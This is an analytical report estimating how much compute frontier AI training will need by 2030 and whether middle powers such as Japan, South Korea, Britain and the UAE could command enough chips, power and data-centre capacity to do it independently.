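# Which middle powers could train frontier-scale AI models independently by 2030

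## What frontier-scale training is and what it means to do it independently

Frontier-scale training means producing an AI model with about as much computing power, or compute, as the largest models of its time. A few companies do it, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and the rest of the world mostly uses their models. Several other governments want models of their own. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes some of their efforts. Japan has backed a venture called Noetra to build models for robots and industry, South Korea supports rival domestic consortia, and in July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large computing sites, which it calls AI "gigafactories". Whether these efforts can produce a leading model depends largely on how much compute such a model takes and who ultimately controls the computers.

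### How developers make a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model produces in response to an input. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). It predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

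Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers, so reinforcement learning can run at scale without a human judge. This method has produced much of the recent progress in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

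Before either stage, developers use a great deal of compute to try out ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind its released models. Final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing their shares. The final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

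The term "training run" normally means only the computation that produces one finished model. Based on the figures above, a developer that works as these three did uses roughly four to ten times the compute of its final runs in total. A latecomer might need less, since it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu rightly draw few conclusions from three companies.

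Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so the two compete for them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and inference. Inference consists of many separate requests that can go to whichever chips are free, while a large training run usually needs thousands of chips working in sync for months. A country can therefore have many AI chips but none to spare for training its own model, because they are all busy serving customers.

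### Counting operations, chips and power

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or one multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's model database, gives a rule of thumb that needs only two facts about a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

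The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developer passes over the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 12 followed by 24 zeros. This is usually written as 1.2e25 FLOP, where the number after the "e" is the power of ten.

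Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters active for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion total parameters, 200 billion of them active per token, would take the same 1.2e25 FLOP to train on the same data. Estimating compute from the total parameter count, the figure national programmes tend to announce, can therefore give a result ten times too high. The rule also fits reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts, which requires inference.

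AI chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which covers its data-centre estimates, puts the H100's peak at 1.979e15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of it, according to Epoch AI. At 40%, training the invented model on 10,000 H100s would take about two and a half weeks.

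H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, and Denain and Wu assume that it reaches only 15–35% of that peak in pretraining. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ by a factor of two in how much training they can do.

Data centre announcements give power figures more often than chip counts. The relevant figure is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads bring a site's total to 20–50% above its IT power. A standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. With the 14% that Epoch AI allows for networking and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 175 to 220 megawatts for the whole site. A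 promised "gigawatt" may therefore mean one gigawatt of IT power, or only about 0.7 if the figure covers the whole site.

The chips' age matters even more, because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's fleet grew roughly ninefold in power, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its compute grew about 17-fold, to some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. A data center's power capacity is therefore a poor guide to its compute unless one also knows which chips it will contain.

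### A frontier that moves

People commonly define frontier models either by a fixed threshold of training compute or by comparison with other models. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 1e26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 1e25. Epoch AI, in its work on the length of training runs, instead counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out.

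Fixed compute thresholds let lawmakers tell a company in advance whether a duty applies, but they are a poor guide to who is keeping up with the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the world's largest data centre could have done more than 20 training runs every month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading data centre at 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and 1.4 million in 2026.

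Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest run in that estimate is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. If a government takes two years to build a machine just big enough to repeat that run, and the trend holds, the leaders will be training models with 25 times as much compute by the time the machine is ready.

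A model as good as last year's best is still useful, and may be all a government needs for a civil service assistant or a system that handles its national language well. The government can also adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Brookings observes that cheap Chinese open-weight models, not far from the frontier, weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. But a state that relies on these models depends on others continuing to release them, and it has not shown that it can train at the frontier.

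### Who counts as a middle power

"Middle power" is an old and disputed term in international relations, and writers on AI define it in different ways. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use it for places that host no frontier developer but influence how others deploy and regulate models. They count a place as hosting a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there has trained a model at or above California's threshold of 1e26 operations. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though with estimated compute below that threshold. The sample includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers, but leaves out Saudi Arabia. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose usage they adapt, applies the term more narrowly to the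 most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* uses it for countries that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but can't develop frontier AI.

These definitions were made for questions about regulation and strategy. Under them, a country that trained a frontier model would stop being a middle power. For a question about training, it makes more sense to define middle powers by their resources, and to count any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, energy or industry to attempt frontier training. This definition includes Saudi Arabia and excludes states whose importance lies in the rules they write.

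Britain is the hard case. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, has its headquarters in London. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, second only to OpenAI. But it is part of Google, an American company that owns the chips. Schwab and colleagues list Britain among their middle powers, which fits their headquarters test only if the parent company's headquarters is what counts. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also treats Britain as a middle power. Chatham House writes that British research nurtured DeepMind "but the country could not keep it", and that Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million. This account seems right. Britain has the researchers, which is an advantage, but Google decides what DeepMind trains and on which machines.

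### Money, operators and permission

The DeepMind case is about ownership, which is only one way a country can depend on others. "Independently" can mean without foreign money, without foreign operators, or without foreign permission, and a project can be independent in one of these senses but not another.

Money is the most visible of these. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for servers and networks. Few governments can raise that much without outside investors. France is building a large AI campus with Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund owned by Abu Dhabi. Foreign investors may set conditions on who can use the machines, but they cannot easily move a data centre out of the country once they have paid for it.

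An operator has more immediate power, because its staff run the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but 48% by value, and 56% by value among those with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment stands in for compute, and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects. Whatever the exact share, an American-run site in another country may answer to two governments, because a state can claim authority over both its own territory and its companies abroad. Customers can also rent many of these systems remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025), so a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

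The need for permission is harder to see, because a project may need a foreign government's approval even when its investors and operators are all domestic. The leading AI chips are American designs, and the US government decides who may buy them. In 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell one Nvidia chip to China, and later reversed the decision. In June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country with its own model would still have had that model to use, but a similar order about chips could still affect it. The named backers and research partners of Japan's Noetra are Japanese, among them MUFG Bank, Sony and Honda, but its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings concludes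 that it remains exposed to American jurisdiction.

No country is independent in every respect. Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including those that American companies design. The United States also relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), wafers and memory. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries", and Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* reaches much the same conclusion about controlling the whole supply chain, from minerals to applications. The Tony Blair Institute describes sovereignty as a continuum, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) advises governments to calibrate their dependence on others instead of trying to end it.

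That is sensible advice about what governments should want, but it doesn't address how far a particular state could get if its suppliers turned against it. Countries differ a good deal in this respect, even though none makes every part itself. It is useful to distinguish two kinds of compute, which may sit on the same site. Hosted foreign compute consists of chips that a foreign company owns, operates or has reserved for its own use. Compute under national command consists of chips that the government could direct to its own training run, and keep running, against the wishes of foreign suppliers and governments.

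For each country, the question is whether by 2030 it could have enough compute under national control to complete a frontier-scale training run. Matching the largest run of 2025 would take 5e26 FLOP, while a leading model may take 3e28 to 2e29 FLOP by the end of the decade. The answer depends equally on how many of the announced chips arrive and how many the government could still use in a crisis.

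## How much compute a leading model will take in 2030

Three sizes of training run can serve as benchmarks for every country: 5e26 FLOP, about the largest run of 2025; 3e28 FLOP, a leading run at the start of 2030 if growth slows; and 2e29 FLOP, a leading run at the start of 2030 if growth stays fast. The two 2030 figures depend on how quickly developers increase training compute, and plausible growth rates give estimates that differ by more than a factor of twenty.

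### The largest runs so far

The 5e26 figure is an estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI's public statements about the training were often vague, so Epoch AI started from known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100 chip-hours and about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but warns that both numbers are significantly uncertain.

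At least one larger run has followed. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a translated New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 1e27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (3DM, 2026), a report on a Chinese games site. The two figures are reasonably consistent. If each chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the cluster would need two to four months to perform 1e27 FLOP, depending on the precision of its arithmetic.

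The compute used in the largest known training run doubled between July 2025 and September 2026, which is slow for this industry. At fivefold growth a year, it would have passed 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, and even 2.5-fold growth would have brought it to about 1.5e27. But there may have been larger runs, because companies don't publish the compute of every model and don't release some models at all.

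Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is under a fifth of the training compute for Grok 4, and it includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He uses a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5e27 for the company's next big pretraining run.

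The lowest benchmark can still stay at 5e26 FLOP, which is a clear test. A state that can complete a run of that size could have matched the biggest known run of 2025. But this won't be a sign of leadership in 2030. Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass 1e26 FLOP in February 2025, and on current trends more than 200 notable models will have passed that level by the start of 2030.

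### Growth to 2030

About four and a half years separate Grok 4's release from the end of 2029, so a projection from it takes one line:

largest run at the end of 2029 = 5e26 × (annual growth)^4.5

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in the result.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Multiple of Grok 4 | Run at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Growth of new chip capacity | 62 | 3e28 FLOP |
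| 3.8× | Rate needed to reach 2e29 FLOP | 400 | 2e29 FLOP |
| 4× | Low end of the trend since 2020 | 510 | 2.6e29 FLOP |
| 5× | Central estimate of that trend | 1,400 | 7e29 FLOP |
| 6× | High end of that trend | 3,200 | 1.6e30 FLOP |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, also extrapolates the trend and projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. That is about 5e29 FLOP if Grok 4 is the baseline.

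The slow benchmark uses the growth rate of the AI chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a developer keeps the same share of the world's chips, gives the same share of its own chips to the final run, and trains for the same length of time, its runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Developers have exceeded that rate by training for longer and taking more of the world's chips, but both have limits.

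Leading developers are still some way from being limited by the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of that. But they could use up the spare capacity quickly. In the newsletter's illustration, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% of it within five years. From then on, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base already close to $1 trillion.

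A rough calculation shows that the fivefold trend would be hard to sustain. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 800 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A run of 7e29 FLOP would occupy about 200 million of them for 100 days. A company that gave a third of its chips to the run, a larger share than developers have usually given, would need three quarters of all the AI chips in the world, so several competing developers could not all do this.

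The limit on the length of training runs is nearer. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a developer that trains for too long loses out to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, reaching 1.5e29 FLOP at the end of 2029. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then face the supply problem again.

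Developers may also see less reason to make the final run so large. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Similarly, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some observers suspect it lacked other companies' improvements in training methods.

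This evidence supports slower growth, but it doesn't show that growth will stop. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and Epoch AI, in a forecast with the electricity research institute EPRI, expects it to keep giving developers a reason to scale up. Developers could also slow down deliberately. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

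### What is physically possible

The fast benchmark comes from a 2024 study of physical limits by Epoch AI, which examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four possible obstacles, Epoch AI estimated the supply one developer could plausibly obtain and the largest training run that supply would allow, assuming runs last two to nine months.

| Obstacle | Plausible supply by 2030 | Largest run |
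|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 FLOP |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 FLOP |
| Delays within and between chips | (a limit on speed, not a supply) | 3e30–1e32 FLOP |

The last obstacle is that each training step has to wait for the one before it, and signals take time to pass through the chips and the links between them. More chips let a developer process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra data teaches the model little. A larger run then needs more steps, and therefore more time, however many chips the developer has. According to these estimates, this becomes a problem only for training runs much larger than those expected in 2030.

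Epoch AI concluded that training runs of around 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity likely to be the tightest constraint, followed by chips. It did not predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, and the low ends of its ranges for electricity and data are well under 2e29. Its analysis of electricity also focused mainly on the United States, which has far more data centres than any middle power.

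Even so, 2e29 FLOP is a sensible fast case. It requires growth of 3.8-fold a year, faster than the chip supply but slower than the trend. It also fits the rough projection of 800 million chips. A developer that had a fifth of them and used a third of its share for the final training run would have about 53 million, close to what the run would need. Starting instead from GPT-6, with 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, gives nearly the same two benchmarks, 2e28 at 2.5-fold growth a year and 2e29 at fivefold.

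The lower figure looks more likely on the evidence since mid-2025. If the record kept growing only as fast as it did between Grok 4 and GPT-6, it would reach about 7e27 FLOP at the end of 2029, short of even the slow benchmark. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the next jump may be bigger. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested that OpenAI's next run could use 400,000 chips, according to 3DM. Running for the same length of time, they would perform at least 4e27 FLOP.

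### From FLOP to chips

A country has chips, not FLOP, so the benchmarks need a conversion:

training compute = chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 100 days

In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.5e21 FLOP. Meeting the benchmarks in that time would therefore take about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 5e26 FLOP, 9 million for 3e28 and 58 million for 2e29.

This formula uses the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. Eight-bit numbers are less precise, but the chip processes them about twice as fast, so a developer that can train with them needs about half as many chips. A developer that trains for nine months instead of 100 days needs little more than a third as many.

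| Benchmark | 16-bit, 100 days | 8-bit, 100 days | 16-bit, nine months | 8-bit, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 145,000 | 73,000 | 54,000 | 27,000 |
| 3e28 FLOP | 9 million | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 2e29 FLOP | 58 million | 29 million | 21 million | 11 million |

Grok 4's training run provides a rough check on the formula. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by 246 million chip-hours gives about 5.6e14 FLOP per second for each H100, which falls between the formula's values of 4e14 at 16 bits and 7.9e14 at 8 bits. At that rate, xAI could have finished the run in 100 days with about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated both the total FLOP and the chip-hours, so this only shows that the numbers are consistent.

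The first column is deliberately cautious because a new national team will probably lose more time to breakdowns than xAI did, and low-precision training is harder to keep stable. The last column is close to the best case. A country whose chips fall short even in the last column cannot reach the benchmark, while one whose chips are sufficient in the first has some margin for mistakes.

The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic matters more on newer chips. On most earlier chips, 8-bit work ran twice as fast as 16-bit. On Nvidia's Rubin generation it runs about 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov's comment in backslashN's thread. A team that could train only in 16-bit would therefore get much less compute from a fleet of Rubin chips than its size in H100-equivalents suggests, and even the first column would overstate what the team could use.

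### From chips to power

Newer chips need less electricity for the same computing power. A megawatt of IT power supports roughly 690 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 provided about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest now running, reaches about 1,200. Meta's Hyperion, due in January 2028, should reach about 2,250.

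Chips should improve further after that. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40% a year, and that of a broader group by 26%. Two more years at those rates would raise Hyperion's figure to between 3,600 and 4,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 4,000. The table below applies these efficiencies to the cautious case of 16-bit arithmetic and a 100-day run.

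| Benchmark | Sites like Abilene (2026) | Sites like Hyperion (2028) | Efficiency on trend (2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 0.12 gigawatts | 0.06 gigawatts | 0.04 gigawatts |
| 3e28 FLOP | 7 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| 2e29 FLOP | 48 gigawatts | 26 gigawatts | 15 gigawatts |

These are figures for IT power, and cooling would add at least a fifth. Eight-bit training would halve them.

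The joint forecast with EPRI is that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It assumes that compute grows four to five times a year, chips improve, and runs lengthen by 10–20% a year. At 2030 efficiency, the fast benchmark falls near the top of that range with 16-bit arithmetic and around the middle with 8-bit. The slow benchmark falls below the range because of its lower growth rate.

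Epoch AI's 2024 study used a different method to estimate that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 6 gigawatts. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using about 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their speed, and the run would last three times as long, so it would need about 200 times as much power. The 6-gigawatt estimate is well under the 15 gigawatts in the table, mostly because it assumes a longer run and faster arithmetic. A government with little electricity but good engineers would have reason to plan for both.

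Electricity supply is hardly an obstacle anywhere to a training run of 5e26 FLOP. By 2028, a single medium-sized data centre could handle one. At that scale, control of the chips is more likely to be the obstacle for a middle power.

### The rest of a developer's fleet

Leading companies have several times as many chips as a single run takes, as estimates by Epoch AI for December 2025 show.

| Developer | Compute used (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
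|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives almost the same answer. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors, and Anthropic's reported spending suggests it has less compute. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI laboratory's chips from those the rest of the company uses for jobs such as choosing advertisements.

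OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models while owning very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their contracts are with companies in their own country, a protection that a middle power renting from the same suppliers would not have.

Experiments and inference take most of the compute. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference in 2025, and roughly a tenth of its research spending went to final runs in 2024. Together, these figures imply that final runs took only about 5% of its compute. In the forecast with EPRI, training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI power. The two may not conflict, because "training" can include large runs that never lead to a released model. In either case, a country with just enough chips for the final run would have none for the experiments needed to prepare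 for it.

Experiments don't all have to happen at once, which reduces the number of extra chips needed. If total research compute is four to ten times that of the final run, and a developer spreads it over a year, a programme built around a 5e26 FLOP run needs 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents working all year. A 3e28 run would require 10 to 24 million, and a 2e29 run 63 to 159 million. These numbers assume that experiments use chips as efficiently as the final run, which they usually don't.

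Inference takes additional compute, but a state has more choice than a company about how much inference to run. OpenAI has around a billion users to serve. A government in a crisis could take chips away from commercial services for a few months, if it had the power.

The leading developers' computing capacity is also growing fast. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's data-centre contracts, the company's capacity should rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028. At Hyperion's efficiency, 15 gigawatts would power more than 30 million H100-equivalents. The real number would be lower because some of the chips will be older, but it would still be ample for a training run of 3e28 FLOP.

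### The largest sites and the time to build them

Nearly all the largest AI data centres are in the United States. In November 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity because its chips were newer. About four in five of the individual power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

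The table combines these power figures with Epoch AI's estimates of each site's computing capacity. A dash marks a figure missing from Epoch AI's lists.

| Site | Main user | Date | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and others | Running | 946 | 1.5 million |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | Running | 824 | 1.0 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | Running | 1,037 | 0.8 million |
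| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | – | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | – | November 2027 | – | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 1,632 | 3.7 million |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | January 2028 | – | 2.0 million |
| New Carlisle, expanded | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1,925 | 1.7 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | Spring 2028 | 2,263 | – |

Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. The shortage of very large models since 2025 therefore seems partly deliberate. Hyperion, which Meta is already building, could do 1.3e28 FLOP in the same time, or 2.5e28 with 8-bit arithmetic. If Meta gave the whole site to a single run, that run could come close to the slow benchmark two years early. The fast benchmark would take the equivalent of eight to sixteen Hyperions, so a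 developer would have to spread the run over many sites.

The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If it kept growing at that pace from Colossus 2 today, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date has 3.7 million. The list covers only sites where construction has started, so a larger one could still be added, though little time remains to build it.

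Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. It counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which it dates from satellite images and permits, until the whole facility can draw one gigawatt. The figure excludes earlier steps such as finding land, securing a grid connection and raising the money. All the sites behind it are American, and their developers include well-funded and experienced companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A first attempt elsewhere would probably take longer.

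To finish a 100-day run by the end of 2029, a developer must have its chips working by late September of that year. Given the build time, construction of a gigawatt site would have to start by about August 2027. For a model to be ready at the end of 2030, the deadline for starting construction would be about August 2028.

A longer training run needs fewer chips, but construction has to start earlier for the run to finish by the same date. After cooling and other overheads, a one-gigawatt facility has roughly 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts left for IT equipment, enough for 1.5 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion's efficiency. That is about a fifth of what a 3e28 run needs in the cautious case. But with 8-bit arithmetic and nine months of uninterrupted training, the same run needs only 1.6 million, which one such facility could just about provide. For that run to finish by the end of 2029, builders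 would have to break ground by the end of February 2027.

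## When computers on a country's soil are under its command

A country can host enough chips for a frontier training run and still have no say in how they are used. By early 2028, the Stargate UAE campus should have about fourteen times as many chips as a 5e26 FLOP run needs in the cautious case, but its main user will be OpenAI. Elsewhere, governments pay for the machines and call them "sovereign", but a foreign company may still run them.

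### What governments call sovereign

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of projects that have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. About 59% of them build infrastructure, 32% develop models and 9% assemble data.

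More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and four fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects involve an American company. Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

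The real shares are probably higher, because the index counts only what projects disclose. Its entry for a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research lists only Spanish and European partners and doesn't name the chips, which will almost certainly be foreign. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since the index came out in April 2026, which could mean that projects are more independent or just that they disclose less.

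The index also counts projects, not computing power. A French research machine with 112 AMD chips and an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each count as one project. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the Abu Dhabi cloud has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, while a 5e26 FLOP training run needs 27,000 in the best case. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, but the totals are hard to interpret because they mix government roadmaps with signed contracts and money already spent.

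About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one. CNAS says all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

### Five tests

Whether a government could use a particular machine for its own training run depends on who controls the machine and what the machine relies on. The same five tests apply to every country.

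| Test | Question | The state is in command if |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns the chips? | The state or a domestic company owns them |
| Operation | Who runs the machines and holds the administrator accounts? | Domestic staff could run the site with its foreign connections cut |
| Reservation | Who has a contract for the capacity? | The government can claim enough of it for the whole run |
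| Permission | Whose export licences and laws can stop supply, software or use? | No foreign government can stop the machines already installed |
| Endurance | How long would the machines work without foreign parts, updates and engineers? | They would last at least as long as the run |

Abu Dhabi's government cloud passes the ownership test but probably not the operation test, because CNAS lists a government department as its owner and the American company Oracle as its operator. In South Korea, SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips its consortium used to train a national model, A.X K1. A domestic company therefore owned the hardware and decided what ran on it, but it would still have to buy any more chips from Nvidia.

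Governments like to announce ownership, but it may matter least in a crisis, because a state can take ownership of property on its territory by decree but can't obtain the administrator passwords that way. The Tony Blair Institute warns about "sovereignty as a service", in which technology companies sell localised clouds or bundles of hardware that look like national control but deepen the customer's dependence. The operation test is meant to identify these arrangements by asking whether the site would keep working if the cable to the operator's headquarters were cut. If it would not, the state does not command it.

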